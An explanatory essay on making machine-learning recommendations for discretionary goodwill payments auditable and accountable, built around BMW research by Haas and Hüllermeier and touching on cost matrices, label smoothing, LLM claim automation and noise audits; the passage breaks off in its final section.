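# Auditability and accountability of machine-learning recommendations for goodwill and other discretionary payments

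## What is a discretionary compensation decision, and who makes it?

Companies sometimes pay customers money they do not owe them. A car maker may pay for part of a repair a year after the car's warranty ran out, and a hotel may take a night off the bill after a guest complains. In a discretionary compensation decision, someone judges whether to pay, or how much, because no rule fixes the answer. Employees have usually made these decisions from experience, helped by guidelines. Large companies also keep records of past decisions, which engineers can use to build a machine-learning model that recommends a payment in each new case. Once such a model is in use, someone has to be able to check its recommendations, and someone has to answer for wrong payments.

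The best-documented case is goodwill at the car maker BMW. A goodwill payment is a payment a manufacturer chooses to make toward a repair after its warranty obligation has ended. Stefan Haas, a BMW employee, developed models for these payments with Eyke Hüllermeier, the computer scientist at LMU Munich who supervised his doctorate. *Machine Learning-Based Prescriptive Analytics for Automating Expert Ratings* (Haas, 2025) reprints their joint papers and describes the process the models would support. The public account of that process therefore comes largely from inside the company. Haas and Hüllermeier also replaced the names of the national markets with letters and kept the period the data cover secret.

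### Warranty, goodwill and insurance

A warranty is a legal obligation. If a customer notices a defect within a legally defined period, the manufacturer must fix it at its own expense, and if it cannot, the customer may be able to withdraw from the purchase. The details vary by country (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024, *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*). Because the duties are clear, a system of fixed rules can process warranty claims fairly easily, and experts need to review only difficult or audited claims.

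Goodwill payments begin when that duty ends, usually after three to five years. Unless a statute on goodwill programmes applies, the manufacturer may adopt any policy it likes, including refusing everyone. It pays for commercial reasons, and Haas and colleagues compare the payments to marketing investments made in the hope that the customer will stay with the brand. The manufacturer may therefore pay two owners different amounts for the same fault at the same mileage without breaking a promise to either.

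An insurance claim lies somewhere between the two. The policy is a contract, and the insurer owes a payment once a covered loss has occurred. The amount is often still open, such as what a ten-year-old sofa was worth on the day before the fire, or what sum makes up for a back injury. The claims handler uses judgement to decide how much the insurer owes. A policyholder who thinks the figure is too low can go to a court or an ombudsman, who will assess it against the wording of the policy and the law of damages. A car owner whose goodwill request fails usually has no such standard to appeal to. We can therefore learn something from insurance about how people and models estimate amounts, but much less about whether a company should pay when it owes nothing.

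### One request at BMW

Suppose a customer brings in a car with a defect after the warranty has ended. The dealer applies to BMW on her behalf, entering the car's mileage and age, a code for the defect, the estimated costs of labour and parts, and the share of each that it would like BMW to pay. The system can add details such as the model and engine series from the vehicle identification number. The dealer can also enter a share that it will pay itself, so the bill may be split between BMW, the dealer and the customer.

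BMW first checks the request against fixed rules written by its experts. If the rules grant it, BMW reimburses the dealer and the process ends. If they reject it, the request goes to an assessor, the employee who judges it and sets the payment. The dealer cannot ask for an assessor at the outset, but may support a rejected request with a written comment and attachments, such as a video of a rattling engine. BMW uses the automatic rule check only in countries where the law does not restrict it.

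Under this design, the rules can approve a request, but only an assessor can finally refuse one.

The assessor chooses a contribution, the share of the requested cost that BMW will pay, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Labour and parts get separate figures. In the example that Haas reprints from the first of the joint papers, a dealer has labour costs of €1,149.82 and parts costs of €903.30 and asks BMW to cover both in full. The assessor might look at the mileage and age of the car, then at the defect, then at whether the owner had the car serviced regularly. Suppose the assessor settles on 50% for labour and 100% for parts:

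- labour: 0.50 × €1,149.82 = €574.91
- parts: 1.00 × €903.30 = €903.30

BMW pays the dealer €1,478.21, which is 72% of the bill. The customer pays the remaining €574.91, unless the dealer covers some of it.

Nothing in the example explains why the labour contribution is 50% rather than 40% or 70%. A model would have to reproduce the discretion behind that choice. Many national markets give their assessors a decision matrix, a table that links the facts of a case to a suggested contribution, but Haas and Hüllermeier write that the outcome is still often a "commercial gut decision" and that practice differs between markets.

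The assessor decides the individual case, but several other people have already narrowed the decision. According to Haas and colleagues, business specialists at BMW's headquarters steer the worldwide goodwill strategy. Their counterparts at the national sales companies, the subsidiaries that run each market, write the local guidelines and supervise the assessors. Internal auditors check that the process follows the company's goals, and managers in quality control have to keep it fair and efficient while controlling costs. The dealer decides what to request, and BMW hardly ever contributes more than that.

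### How many requests, and who settles them

The joint paper of 2022 counts 688,879 requests from five markets. Rules settled 349,488 of them and assessors 339,391, very nearly an even split. The figures by market, as Haas reprints them, are less even:

| Market (largest first) | Share settled by rules | Settled by assessors | Settled by rules | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 46% | 236,825 | 200,831 | 437,656 |
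| C | 56% | 36,752 | 47,278 | 84,030 |
| B | 64% | 27,795 | 48,666 | 76,461 |
| E | 58% | 23,393 | 31,715 | 55,108 |
| A | 59% | 14,626 | 20,998 | 35,624 |
| All five | 51% | 339,391 | 349,488 | 688,879 |

Market D accounts for almost two thirds of requests and has the lowest share settled by rules. In the other markets combined, rules settle about 59% of requests. Each market follows its own goodwill strategy, so the average does not describe any of them particularly well.

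The number of requests per year is harder to establish. Haas and Hüllermeier (2022), in *A Prescriptive Machine Learning Approach for Assessing Goodwill in the Automotive Domain*, write that car manufacturers receive "thousands" a year. In 2024, Haas and colleagues gave a figure of up to several tens of thousands for a manufacturer, and in 2025 Haas wrote that his manufacturer receives hundreds of thousands. The difference may come partly from loose wording and partly from whether the writers meant one company or the whole industry. The total of 688,879 cannot be converted to a yearly figure, because nobody outside BMW knows how many years it covers.

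The reported share of manual work also varies. The 2022 paper puts it at around half, whereas Haas says in 2025 that most requests need an expert. Both could be true, because the 2022 count covers five selected markets, and any country that restricts automatic assessment would add only manual cases to the company's total. Either way, assessors handle a very large number of requests, and the models learn from their decisions.

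### What is at stake

In the example, the decision can change the customer's repair bill by up to €2,053.12. The dealer has to deal with the customer in person and may also lose money. BMW's records distinguish requests that dealers file before a repair from those they file afterwards. A dealer that repairs first must either collect the unpaid share from the customer or cover it. A generous contribution pleases the dealer's customer at the manufacturer's expense.

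Consultants have noticed the same incentive in warranty repairs. In a podcast episode of McKinsey's *Voices on Quality*, Andreas Haunreiter, an associate partner at the firm, says that dealers sometimes replace a part near the end of the warranty period, even though it may be sound, to get good feedback from the customer. He puts warranty and goodwill together at 1% to 4% of manufacturers' sales and adds that goodwill after the warranty can occur in up to 10% of cases, especially at premium brands. These are McKinsey's own numbers, and the firm advises manufacturers on cutting these costs. Because the 1% to 4% figure includes warranty, it is at best an upper limit on what goodwill costs.

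The manufacturer can err in both directions. If a contribution seems too low, it may lose a customer; if it is too high, it has spent money for nothing. Haas calls goodwill assessment a high-stakes financial process for this reason. The label may seem strong for a matter of a few hundred euros, and it is a label that readers will more readily associate with medicine or aviation. An assessor decides who pays for a repair, not whether the car is fit to drive. (Haas does mention safety implications in his abstract, but the reasons he gives for the label concern money and customer satisfaction.)

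The volume of requests makes the label plausible. One step on the scale, ten percentage points, is worth €205.31 on the combined bill in the example. If we assume, for illustration, that all 339,391 requests that went to assessors carried bills of that size, going one step too high each time would have cost BMW about €70 million, while going one step too low would have left customers and dealers to pay the same amount. Neither habit would be visible in any single case. Haas and colleagues also warn that very different answers to similar requests can damage the manufacturer's reputation.

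### Support, automation, audit and account

Haas and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized prescriptive machine learning for uncertainty-aware automated decision making*, distinguish ways of using a model in this process according to who controls the final decision.

In **decision support**, the model recommends and a person decides. The model might suggest 70% for parts, but if the assessor reads the dealer's comment and thinks 50% is more appropriate, BMW pays 50%. In their 2022 paper, Haas and Hüllermeier proposed starting this way and automating some requests later. They considered the risk of a wrong payment low as long as an expert has the last word. That may be right, but it assumes that the expert judges the case rather than simply accepting the model's figure.

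An **automated decision** takes effect without a person judging the individual case. For example, BMW makes an automated decision when it grants a request under its rules and pays the dealer without an assessor opening the file. By this definition, BMW had automated 349,488 decisions in the five markets before any model was involved. A model would base the decision on a pattern extracted from past cases instead of a written rule that anyone can read. It could also decide only the clearer cases and leave the rest to assessors.

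**Auditability** means that an independent person can reconstruct a decision, test it against a stated standard and reach a supported verdict. A much more modest BMW scheme, BMW Empower, is a good example. Under the terms in BMW's bulletin to its American dealers (2018), dealers' staff could spend up to $1,000 per vehicle on customers with a complaint during the first 36 months after delivery. The money could go on dinner, flowers or a lease payment, but not on repairs, so these were not goodwill payments as defined above. They were still discretionary; BMW called the programme "discretionary and not an obligation". For each claim, the dealer had to record the complaint, the reason for the offer and exactly what it had given, and attach documents supporting the amount.

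An auditor with that file can reconstruct the decision and check whether the dealer kept to the $1,000 limit. The bulletin also requires the gift to be "proportional to the issue", and two competent auditors might disagree about whether theatre tickets met that requirement for a customer who had waited too long for his car, but they would be judging the same facts by the same standard. An auditor who looks into a gut decision on a repair may find the mileage, the defect and a figure of 50%, with no explanation of how the figure was reached. A model can leave the auditor in the same position. Haas and colleagues report that the people responsible for goodwill at BMW demanded auditability because the model's recommendations came without reasons, so experts could not check whether the model followed the company's strategy.

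**Accountability** is a relation between people or organisations in which someone must explain and justify a decision to others, who can question it and impose consequences. The American programme also has accountability, since the dealer must justify its claim, BMW may audit it, and a dealer that uses the programme excessively or inappropriately can lose access. Auditability and accountability can each exist without the other. A dealer might keep immaculate records that nobody at BMW asks to see, or an assessor might be reprimanded for a payment that no one can reconstruct.

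## How does a model learn what to pay?

Haas and Hüllermeier train their model on BMW's records of requests that assessors have judged. A learning algorithm searches for a function that takes the facts in a record and returns a percentage close to the assessor's. The function may also give plausible percentages for requests that no assessor has judged.

Haas classifies this as **behavioural cloning**, which means training a model to reproduce experts' decisions without data on how those decisions turned out. His records do not show whether a customer who received 50% was satisfied or later bought another BMW. The model can therefore learn what assessors usually pay, but not which payments were worth making.

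Hüllermeier (2021), in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making*, contrasts this kind of task with ordinary prediction. Tomorrow's weather does not depend on the forecast, and anyone can later compare the two. A doctor's choice of therapy cannot be checked this way, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared under every other therapy. Choosing a goodwill payment is similar. When the model matches an assessor's decision to pay 50%, we know only that it has copied the assessor, who may have been careless or biased. Haas and Hüllermeier (2022) nevertheless considered imitating assessors a reasonable first step.

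### The inputs

The 2022 model uses 28 facts about each request, including the vehicle data, costs and requested percentages from the dealer's application. Others include whether the owner had the car serviced regularly.

The algorithm needs numbers, so Haas and Hüllermeier rescale mileage and costs to a common range. When a field has only a few possible values, such as car or motorbike, they give each value its own yes-or-no column. Defect codes and vehicle series have too many values for that, so a hashing formula assigns each value to one of a fixed number of columns, and unrelated values can end up in the same column. Hashing saves space but makes it harder to tell later what difference a particular defect code made.

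### Two layers

Assessors mostly pay 0% or 100%. Among the partial payments, 50% is especially common and 90% is the rarest. An algorithm that aims only for exact matches can do quite well on such data by ignoring the rare percentages. When the assessor paid 100%, it would also treat a recommendation of 90% as just as wrong as one of 0%. Measuring the error in percentage points would solve the second problem, but Haas and Hüllermeier argue that paying nothing, paying part and paying everything also differ in kind. They therefore split the decision into two layers.

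The ranking layer chooses between no payment (rank 1), a partial payment (rank 2) and full payment (rank 3). Following a method that Li and Lin published in 2006, it makes two yes-or-no predictions: whether BMW should pay anything, and whether it should pay in full. The rank is one plus the number of yeses:

r(x) = 1 + f(x, 1) + f(x, 2)

where f(x, 1) is 1 if the model predicts some payment and f(x, 2) is 1 if it predicts full payment. Each is otherwise 0.

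If the result is a partial payment, a regression model in the percentage layer predicts a percentage. The software rounds it to one of the steps from 10% to 90%, then caps it at what the dealer asked for. For example, a prediction of 47.3 becomes a recommendation of 50%, or 40% if the dealer asked for only 40%.

Both layers use XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results. It works very well on this kind of table. A person can read any single tree but would struggle to interpret the sum.

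### The cost matrix

Some mistakes matter more to a company than others, and a cost matrix is a table that assigns a number to each kind of mistake. A simplified example shows how much depends on these numbers. Suppose that, judging by similar past requests, there is a 45% chance that an assessor would pay nothing, a 20% chance of a partial payment and a 35% chance of full payment. Suppose also that a recommendation costs 1 if it is one rank away from the assessor's decision and 2 if it is two ranks away. The expected cost of recommending nothing is then 0.20 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 0.90. We can work out the other recommendations in the same way, and then repeat the exercise with underpaying or overpaying three times as costly:

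| Recommendation | Equal costs | Underpaying costs three times as much | Overpaying costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.70 | **0.90** |
| Partial | **0.80** | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Full | 1.10 | **1.10** | 3.30 |

When underpaying and overpaying carry equal penalties, a partial payment has the lowest expected penalty, even though it is the decision an assessor is least likely to make. The best recommendation becomes full payment if the penalty for underpaying is three times as large, and no payment if the penalty for overpaying is three times as large. The facts of the case and the probabilities are the same under all three settings.

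The example is a simplification because it applies the costs at the moment of decision, to probabilities that the model has already worked out. Haas and Hüllermeier apply them earlier, during training. They published two matrices, one meant to favour customers and one meant to favour the manufacturer. In each cell below, the customer-oriented cost comes first:

| Assessor's decision | Model recommends none | Model recommends partial | Model recommends full |
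|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 5 / 10 | 10 / 30 |
| Partial | 10 / 5 | 0–5 / 0–5 | 5 / 10 |
| Full | 30 / 10 | 10 / 5 | 0 / 0 |

The middle cell is a range because a partial recommendation can still have the wrong percentage, and the cost grows with the error.

The training procedure turns these costs into weights. For each yes-or-no prediction, the weight of a past case is the difference between two neighbouring costs in its row. When the prediction is whether to pay anything, a request that an assessor paid in full has a weight of 30 − 10 = 20 under the customer-oriented matrix, and a request that an assessor refused has a weight of 5 − 0 = 5. One full payment counts as much as four refusals. Under the manufacturer-oriented matrix, the weights are 5 and 10, so one refusal counts as much as two full payments.

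For a group of similar requests that assessors either refused or paid in full, we can calculate what each version would recommend if it fit the weighted records perfectly. The customer-oriented version would recommend refusal only if assessors had paid fewer than 20% of the requests, and full payment if they had paid more than a third. The manufacturer-oriented version would recommend refusal if they had paid fewer than two thirds, and full payment only if they had paid more than 80%. If assessors had paid half the requests, the customer-oriented version would therefore recommend full payment and the manufacturer-oriented version would recommend refusal.

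The cost matrix is therefore a payment policy, but a manager would find it hard to read because the costs have no unit. Haas and Hüllermeier describe the scale as abstract. Nobody can tell from the number 30 how many euros BMW is prepared to spend to avoid disappointing a customer. After training, the policy is spread through the trees, and changing it requires retraining the model.

### How closely the model matches the assessors

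Haas and Hüllermeier tested the model by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the records into ten parts, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. The figures below are for the customer-oriented matrix. Haas and Hüllermeier write that the figures for the other matrix look very similar.

| Market | Correct rank, labour | Correct rank, parts | Average error in partial payments, labour | Average error in partial payments, parts |
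|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.7% | 88.9% | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| B | 90.4% | 86.9% | 5.1 points | 5.7 points |
| C | 92.6% | 94.9% | 4.5 points | 6.5 points |
| D | 85.7% | 87.2% | 1.3 points | 4.6 points |
| E | 88.1% | 88.7% | 7.2 points | 7.0 points |

"Correct" means that the model chose the same rank as the assessor. The average over the five markets is about 89% for both labour and parts. This average counts each market equally, although market D has by far the most requests and the lowest figure for labour. Weighting each market by the number of requests its assessors handled lowers the average to about 87% for labour and 88% for parts.

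The paper does not compare the model with any alternative, so it is hard to say how much of this success is due to the design. According to the published counts for market A, assessors refused 586 of the 1,462 requests for parts in the test set. A crude baseline that refused every request would have agreed with them 40% of the time, and the model clearly learned much more than that.

It is less clear whether the model needed two layers. In a 2023 paper, Haas and Hüllermeier used as their baseline a plain classifier that chooses directly among the eleven percentages and ignores their order. It matched the assessor's exact percentage in 86% to 93% of cases for labour and 87% to 90% for parts. An exact match is harder to achieve than a correct rank, so the simpler model appears to have done at least as well. However, the two papers use different selections of data, so settling the question would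 require testing both models on the same records.

The counts for market A also show what the choice of matrix does in practice:

| Parts, market A | Customer-oriented | Manufacturer-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Same rank as the assessor | 1,321 (90.4%) | 1,332 (91.1%) |
| Higher rank than the assessor | 126 | 79 |
| Lower rank than the assessor | 15 | 51 |
| Full payments recommended | 620 | 550 |

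The two models are almost equally accurate, yet one recommends 70 more full payments than the other on the same 1,462 requests. Anyone who checked only the accuracy would miss this change in policy. The manufacturer-oriented model still errs upwards more often than downwards. It is manufacturer-oriented only relative to the other model, and will not necessarily recommend less than the assessors paid.

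### Inputs an auditor would question

An auditor might start with the percentage the dealer asks for. The model uses it as both an input and a cap, so a customer's payment depends on how hard her dealer negotiates. Suppose two customers own identical cars with the same defect, and one dealer asks BMW for 100% of the parts cost while the other asks for 60%. The second customer cannot receive more than 60%, however strong her case. Using the dealer's request as an input may reduce her payment further, since the trees can learn that assessors often granted, say, 50% when dealers asked for 60%.

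This is defensible. Assessors also see the dealer's request, and a model without it would probably copy their decisions less accurately. The request may also contain useful information, as when a dealer asks for less because he knows that the owner neglected the car. But some dealers may ask for less because they are shy about asking, and the records do not show which reason applies. If dealers worked out how the model responds, they would have every reason to ask for 100% each time, and requests would soon give BMW no useful information.

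The model ignores the dealer's comment and attachments, which Haas and Hüllermeier treated as "soft" facts that would require language processing. Assessors, however, could read them. An assessor might pay in full because a comment explains that the owner had complained of the same rattle while the car was still under warranty. The training record would then contain a payment of 100% with no visible cause, and the algorithm would either treat it as noise or attribute it to something else in the record, perhaps the engine series. When a new request comes with a similar comment, the model cannot take the comment into account, even though requests with comments are the ones it is meant to help with.

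The vehicle series roughly indicates the price of the car. Haas and Hüllermeier note that some markets may want to treat all customers equally, whatever they spent, while others may want to favour owners of expensive cars. A model with the series among its inputs can reproduce such a preference even if nobody at BMW decided to adopt it.

### Changing the answers instead of the costs

In *Rectifying Bias in Ordinal Observational Data Using Unimodal Label Smoothing*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2023) instead set the policy by altering the answers the model learns from.

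Normally, a record in which the assessor paid 50% counts as evidence that 50% was right and the other ten percentages were equally wrong. Label smoothing moves some of the probability to those other percentages. Unimodal smoothing does this with a single peak, so the probability falls steadily on either side of it. The observed percentage keeps 1 − α of the probability, with α between 0 and 1, and the other percentages share the remaining α in proportion to α^d, where d is the number of steps from the observed one. If α is 0.2, a record of 50% becomes a distribution with about 80% of the probability at 50%, 8% each at 40% and 60%, 1.6% each at 30% and 70%, and very little elsewhere. The model then learns to match the whole distribution.

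The probability can also move in only one direction. In the "cautious" version it moves towards lower payments, and high payments fall the most. For a recorded payment of 100%, half the probability stays at 100%, a quarter moves to 90%, an eighth to 80%, and so on. The average of that distribution is about 90%, so the model learns from a somewhat lower payment than the assessor chose. A refusal stays unchanged. The "generous" version does the reverse, leaving full payments unchanged and turning a refusal into a distribution with an average of about 10%.

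Haas and Hüllermeier tested both versions in four markets, again with ten-fold cross-validation, and added up how much more or less the model would have paid than the assessors. For labour in one of the markets, the average results per test were as follows (they do not state the currency):

| Training answers | Exact matches | Paid too little | Paid too much | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
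| Unchanged | 90.6% | 20,810 | 22,221 | +1,410 |
| Generous | 90.2% | 11,788 | 34,593 | +22,805 |
| Cautious | 90.4% | 30,888 | 14,396 | −16,492 |

The proportion of exact matches changes by less than half a percentage point, while the net payment changes by more than 39,000. As with the cost matrix, a large change in policy barely affects accuracy.

The generous version raises overpayment and lowers underpayment in all eight comparisons, which cover labour and parts in each of the four markets. The cautious version lowers overpayment in all eight and raises underpayment in seven. In the eighth, underpayment falls from 264,673 to 54,350, with a standard deviation of 109,682. That may well be a misprint, since the figure is so far out of line with the others. In some markets, even the cautious version overpays by more than it underpays, because the plain classifier's overpayment already exceeded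 its underpayment by so much.

The same method also has less political uses. One variant smooths common answers more than rare ones, on the theory that an assessor who picks an unusual figure such as 30% has probably thought about it. This reduced the average error in seven of eight comparisons, but by less than the usual variation between test sets. Another variant smooths older records more heavily to deal with **concept drift**, a change over time in the decisions made on the same facts. Haas and Hüllermeier tried it in three markets, testing on the most recent tenth of the data. The average error fell in all six comparisons, at most from 8.9 to 8.5 percentage points.

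All these variants assume that the best alternative to the observed payment is a nearby one, an assumption Haas himself questions in his 2025 thesis. For a controversial request, some assessors might refuse and others might pay in full. The realistic alternative to 0% is then 100%, and smoothing the refusal towards 10% or 20% moves the model towards an answer no assessor would have given.

### Models that people can read

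The 2022 and 2023 experiments both rely on boosted trees. Haas also suggests considering generalised additive models, which people can read directly. Such a model calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up:

score = b + g₁(mileage) + g₂(age) + g₃(defect) + …

Each g can be a curve of almost any shape, and anyone can plot it. In an invented example, the calculation starts at 55%, subtracts 15 points for high mileage, and adds 10 for regular servicing and 20 for the type of defect, which gives 70%. An auditor could see from the curve for the dealer's requested percentage how much a high request added to the recommendation. With boosted trees, she would need a separate method to estimate this.

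Haas writes, citing other research, that additive models lose hardly any accuracy on tabular data. That makes them attractive for goodwill, although it doesn't prove they would be accurate on BMW's records. Their main weakness is that a simple sum cannot represent how inputs interact. A car's age, for example, may matter a lot for a worn battery and very little for a manufacturing flaw in the paint. Developers can add terms for particular pairs of inputs, but this makes the model less simple. An additive model would also copy the assessors' habits just as the trees do, and developers could steer it just as easily with a cost matrix or smoothed answers, but people would be able to see the result.

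### Language models

The model at BMW works on tables, so it does not use the dealer's comments, which a large language model can read. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) show what this might look like for vehicle warranties in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*. They had about two million claims from PCMI, which makes warranty administration software and employs one of the co-authors. In each claim, a technician had described the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault and the correction, meaning the repair carried out.

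The researchers ran a small, open version of DeepSeek-R1, with eight billion parameters, on their own premises so that no claims data left the organisation. They fine-tuned it to produce the correction from the complaint and the cause. They kept the original weights fixed, added the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, to each selected weight matrix W, and trained only B and A, which requires far less computing than retraining the whole model. The fine-tuned model produced output nearly identical to the repair on record in about 80% of the cases they evaluated, and did substantially better than commercial general-purpose models.

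This is impressive, but the task is much easier to check than goodwill. The model recommends a repair, such as replacing a part, not an amount of money. The technician records a repair that happened, whereas an assessor who enters 50% is recording a choice. Mo and colleagues deliberately separated the interpretation of text from the financial calculation. A car maker could do the same by having a language model extract a few facts from the dealer's comment, such as an earlier complaint about the same noise, and pass them to a payment model as extra inputs. An auditor could then compare the extracted facts with the comment. The car maker would be wise to test this on untidy text, because Mo and colleagues had removed badly incomplete descriptions and administrative notes from their data.

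Letting a language model decide the payment is riskier. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) used public complaints on the social network X to build 2,500 simulated complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery companies. One language model played the customer and revealed the details gradually, while another played the service agent and could offer up to $200 in goodwill. These payments compensate for bad service rather than cover repairs after a warranty expires, but they are also discretionary.

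The agents tended to offer money before the customer had revealed much about the problem. Qwen3-32B, an open model, made its first offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed about 19% of the relevant information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two best performers overall, tended to make its first offer later, but still did so within two replies in 79% of conversations. When the researchers gave agents all the information at the start, the agents handled complaints better and offered moderately more money, which suggests that the early offers were poorly informed but not necessarily too generous.

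The size of the offer also depended heavily on the model. For the most serious complaints, Qwen3-32B offered an average of about $70 and Llama 3.3 70B about $12. A company that replaced Qwen with Llama would cut its average offer for these complaints to about a sixth, changing its goodwill policy without anyone having written down a cost matrix or decided to be less generous.

Ng and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on good conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Its average offer fell from $86 to $45, while its score for handling complaints rose from 2.95 to 3.58 out of 5. Written procedures also improved the scores of all four models tested with them, and did so more than examples of past cases. This counts slightly against behavioural cloning, which learns only from past cases, although a language model that reads a few examples learns very differently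 from trees trained on thousands.

The study has no human agents for comparison, so we do not know whether people would have waited longer before offering money. Language models also played the customers and scored the conversations, and some of the agents, such as GPT-4o, were already old when the study appeared. An auditor would still worry that Qwen3-32B's average offer ranged from $57.50 to $70.90 across five runs of the same sample of 100 complaints.

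## What counts as a correct payment when there is no right amount?

Qwen3-32B's average offers for the same complaints were inconsistent, but nobody can say which was closest to the right amount. Goodwill poses the same problem. Haas and Hüllermeier's model chose the same rank as the assessor in about 89% of cases, which measures agreement with the assessor rather than correctness. If the assessor was stingy, an equally stingy recommendation still counts as a success.

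### Why there are no outcomes

BMW cannot judge a payment by its results because it does not know what the payment achieved. According to Haas, assessors get no immediate feedback from customers, and a customer may not buy her next car for years. Haas also points out that it is unclear which outcome should count, since a payment might please a customer without leading to another sale.

Nobody can observe what would have happened after a different payment, so Hüllermeier suggests looking for a "practicable" model rather than an optimal one. A practicable model balances value, cost, fairness and other aims appropriately. This is a sensible goal, but someone at the company still has to decide what balance is appropriate.

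Researchers usually run experiments to learn about unseen alternatives. BMW could assign different contributions to similar customers at random and compare how many came back. Haas considers this ethically questionable, because some people would miss out on a payment that would have helped them. Hüllermeier has a similar objection to algorithms that learn by trial and error, which often need thousands of trials to find a good policy.

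These objections seem stronger in medicine than in goodwill. BMW does not owe the money, and it could add one step to the assessor's figure for a random half of borderline requests, so that no customer would receive less than she does now. Suppose that half of these customers normally buy another BMW, and that an extra ten percentage points would raise the proportion to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, BMW would need about 9,800 customers in each group. If every bill were the €2,053.12 of the earlier example, the extra payments would cost about €2 million. A manufacturer with hundreds of thousands of requests a year might discover that it was wasting much more. However, it would have to wait years for the answer, and the experiment would measure loyalty rather than fairness.

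If requests reach assessors in no particular order, customers get a generous or a strict assessor by chance, so a company that dislikes the idea of a lottery may already be running one. It could compare the two groups' later purchases if it recorded who judged each request and can link the requests to sales.

### Patterns in the assessors' decisions

Haas has no outcomes to check the decisions against, so he looks for signs of bias in the decisions themselves. He attributes the U shape of the contributions, with peaks at 0% and 100%, to a preference for extreme answers that researchers have also found on other rating scales. He explains the cluster at 50%, and a similar preference for 30% and 70% over 10% and 90%, as a way to save effort, because a figure in the middle takes less thought.

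The explanation for the cluster at 50% is the more convincing of the two, because repairs seem unlikely to deserve exactly half more often than 40% or 60%. However, a decision matrix that suggests 50% would also produce the cluster. We cannot call a distribution biased without knowing roughly what it should look like, and the U shape may simply reflect the requests. A manufacturing flaw in a well-kept car might merit full payment, and an engine ruined by neglect might merit nothing. Assessors also see only the requests that BMW's rules have rejected, so their records don't include the easy approvals.

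The decisions also change over time. Haas plots the average contribution in two markets for each fortnight and writes that the budget, current sales and marketing needs can influence assessors. Two owners with identical cars and identical faults may therefore receive different amounts because they applied in different months. Hüllermeier notes that decisions can also compete with one another, as when a university's decision to admit an applicant to a course with limited places depends on who else applied. An assessor with a limited budget may likewise refuse a claim in November that she would have paid in March, for reasons unrelated to the car.

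This drift makes the model's accuracy depend on the date. Cross-validation usually mixes old and new records, so a model can learn from decisions that assessors made after the ones in the test set. In actual use, it would have only past decisions to learn from. A model that agrees with 90% of last year's decisions may be applying a policy the company has since dropped.

Haas writes that, in extreme cases, one expert may choose 0% and another 100% for the same input. He trained a classifier that assigns a probability to each of the eleven percentages, and for some requests the probabilities had two peaks far apart. Assessors may disagree about such requests, or they may have had information that was missing from the model's input, perhaps from a dealer's comment. The records don't show which explanation is right because each request has only one decision, and Haas acknowledges that this conceals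 the ambiguity. To measure disagreement, a company has to give the same file to several people.

### Noise audits

Psychologists have measured how much insurance professionals differ when they judge the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, call unwanted variation of this kind noise, and one of their examples is a company whose answer to a complaint depends on who handles it. Bias is an average error in one direction. A bathroom scale that always shows four pounds too little is biased, and one that shows a different weight each time you step on it is noisy.

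Noise is easier to measure than bias when there is no right answer. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) explain this with a shooting target. If someone erased the target and left only the bullet holes, we could not tell how accurate the shooters were. But if the holes were far apart, we would know they could not all be near the bull's-eye.

The article describes audits at two financial services organisations. Managers wrote realistic case files, and on a single day about 70 professionals in organisation A and about 50 in organisation B each spent around half a day on two to four of them. They gave a dollar amount for each case, as they would in their normal work. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about consistency, so that they would not compare answers. For every pair of people who judged the same case, the researchers then calculated a noise index:

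noise index = difference between the two amounts ÷ average of the two amounts

If one person says $600 and the other $1,000, the index is 400 ÷ 800, or 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%. The average was 48% in organisation A, where cases ranged from 34% to 62%, and 60% in organisation B, where they ranged from 46% to 70%. People with at least five years in the job disagreed about as much, averaging 46% and 62% respectively.

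The 2021 book reports an audit at an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% among underwriters, who set the price of a policy, and 43% among claims adjusters, who set the payout. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* reports that there were 48 underwriters and illustrates the 55% difference with one underwriter quoting $9,500 and another $16,700 for the same risk. The group sizes and results are similar to those in the article, so these may well be the same audits, reported with medians instead of averages. Counting them as separate evidence would be unwise.

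Claims adjusters are the closest of these professionals to goodwill assessors, because they also decide how much of someone's loss a company will pay. However, they work in dollars, which may make their judgments noisier. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) summarises experiments in which people judged personal injury cases. When they rated the defendant's conduct on a short numerical scale, the ratings of one group of six or twelve people predicted those of other groups well. When they awarded damages in dollars, groups that agreed on the ratings could differ by millions. Sunstein explains that a dollar scale has no upper limit and people have no reference for what a fairly large award would be. A goodwill contribution can only range from none of the loss to all of it, so assessors may agree more than adjusters do. However, groups of six or twelve smooth out individual differences,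 whereas a goodwill request is judged by a single assessor.

A percentage scale does not guarantee agreement either. Swiss psychiatrists rate how much work a claimant for disability benefits can still do, from 100% to 0%, and insurers use the rating to calculate the benefit. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* cites earlier findings that expert evaluations without standardised procedures typically reach a reliability of about 0.4, where 1 means perfect agreement. However, *Inter-doctor variations in the assessment of functional incapacities by insurance physicians*, a Dutch study, found that doctors' own characteristics and opinions had very little influence on their disability assessments. Some systematic variation remained, and the researchers thought better guidelines might reduce it. Disability assessors measure something about a person, at least in principle,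 whereas goodwill assessors decide what a company is willing to spend. Goodwill decisions could therefore vary more or less between assessors than disability ratings do, and a company would need to audit its assessors to find out.

Such an audit would need a different index. On a scale that includes zero, an assessor who refuses and one who pays 10% have a noise index of 200%, exactly the same as if the second had paid 100%. Differences in percentage points would make more sense. It would also help to know where the noise comes from. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer treatment, explains the standard division:

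system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

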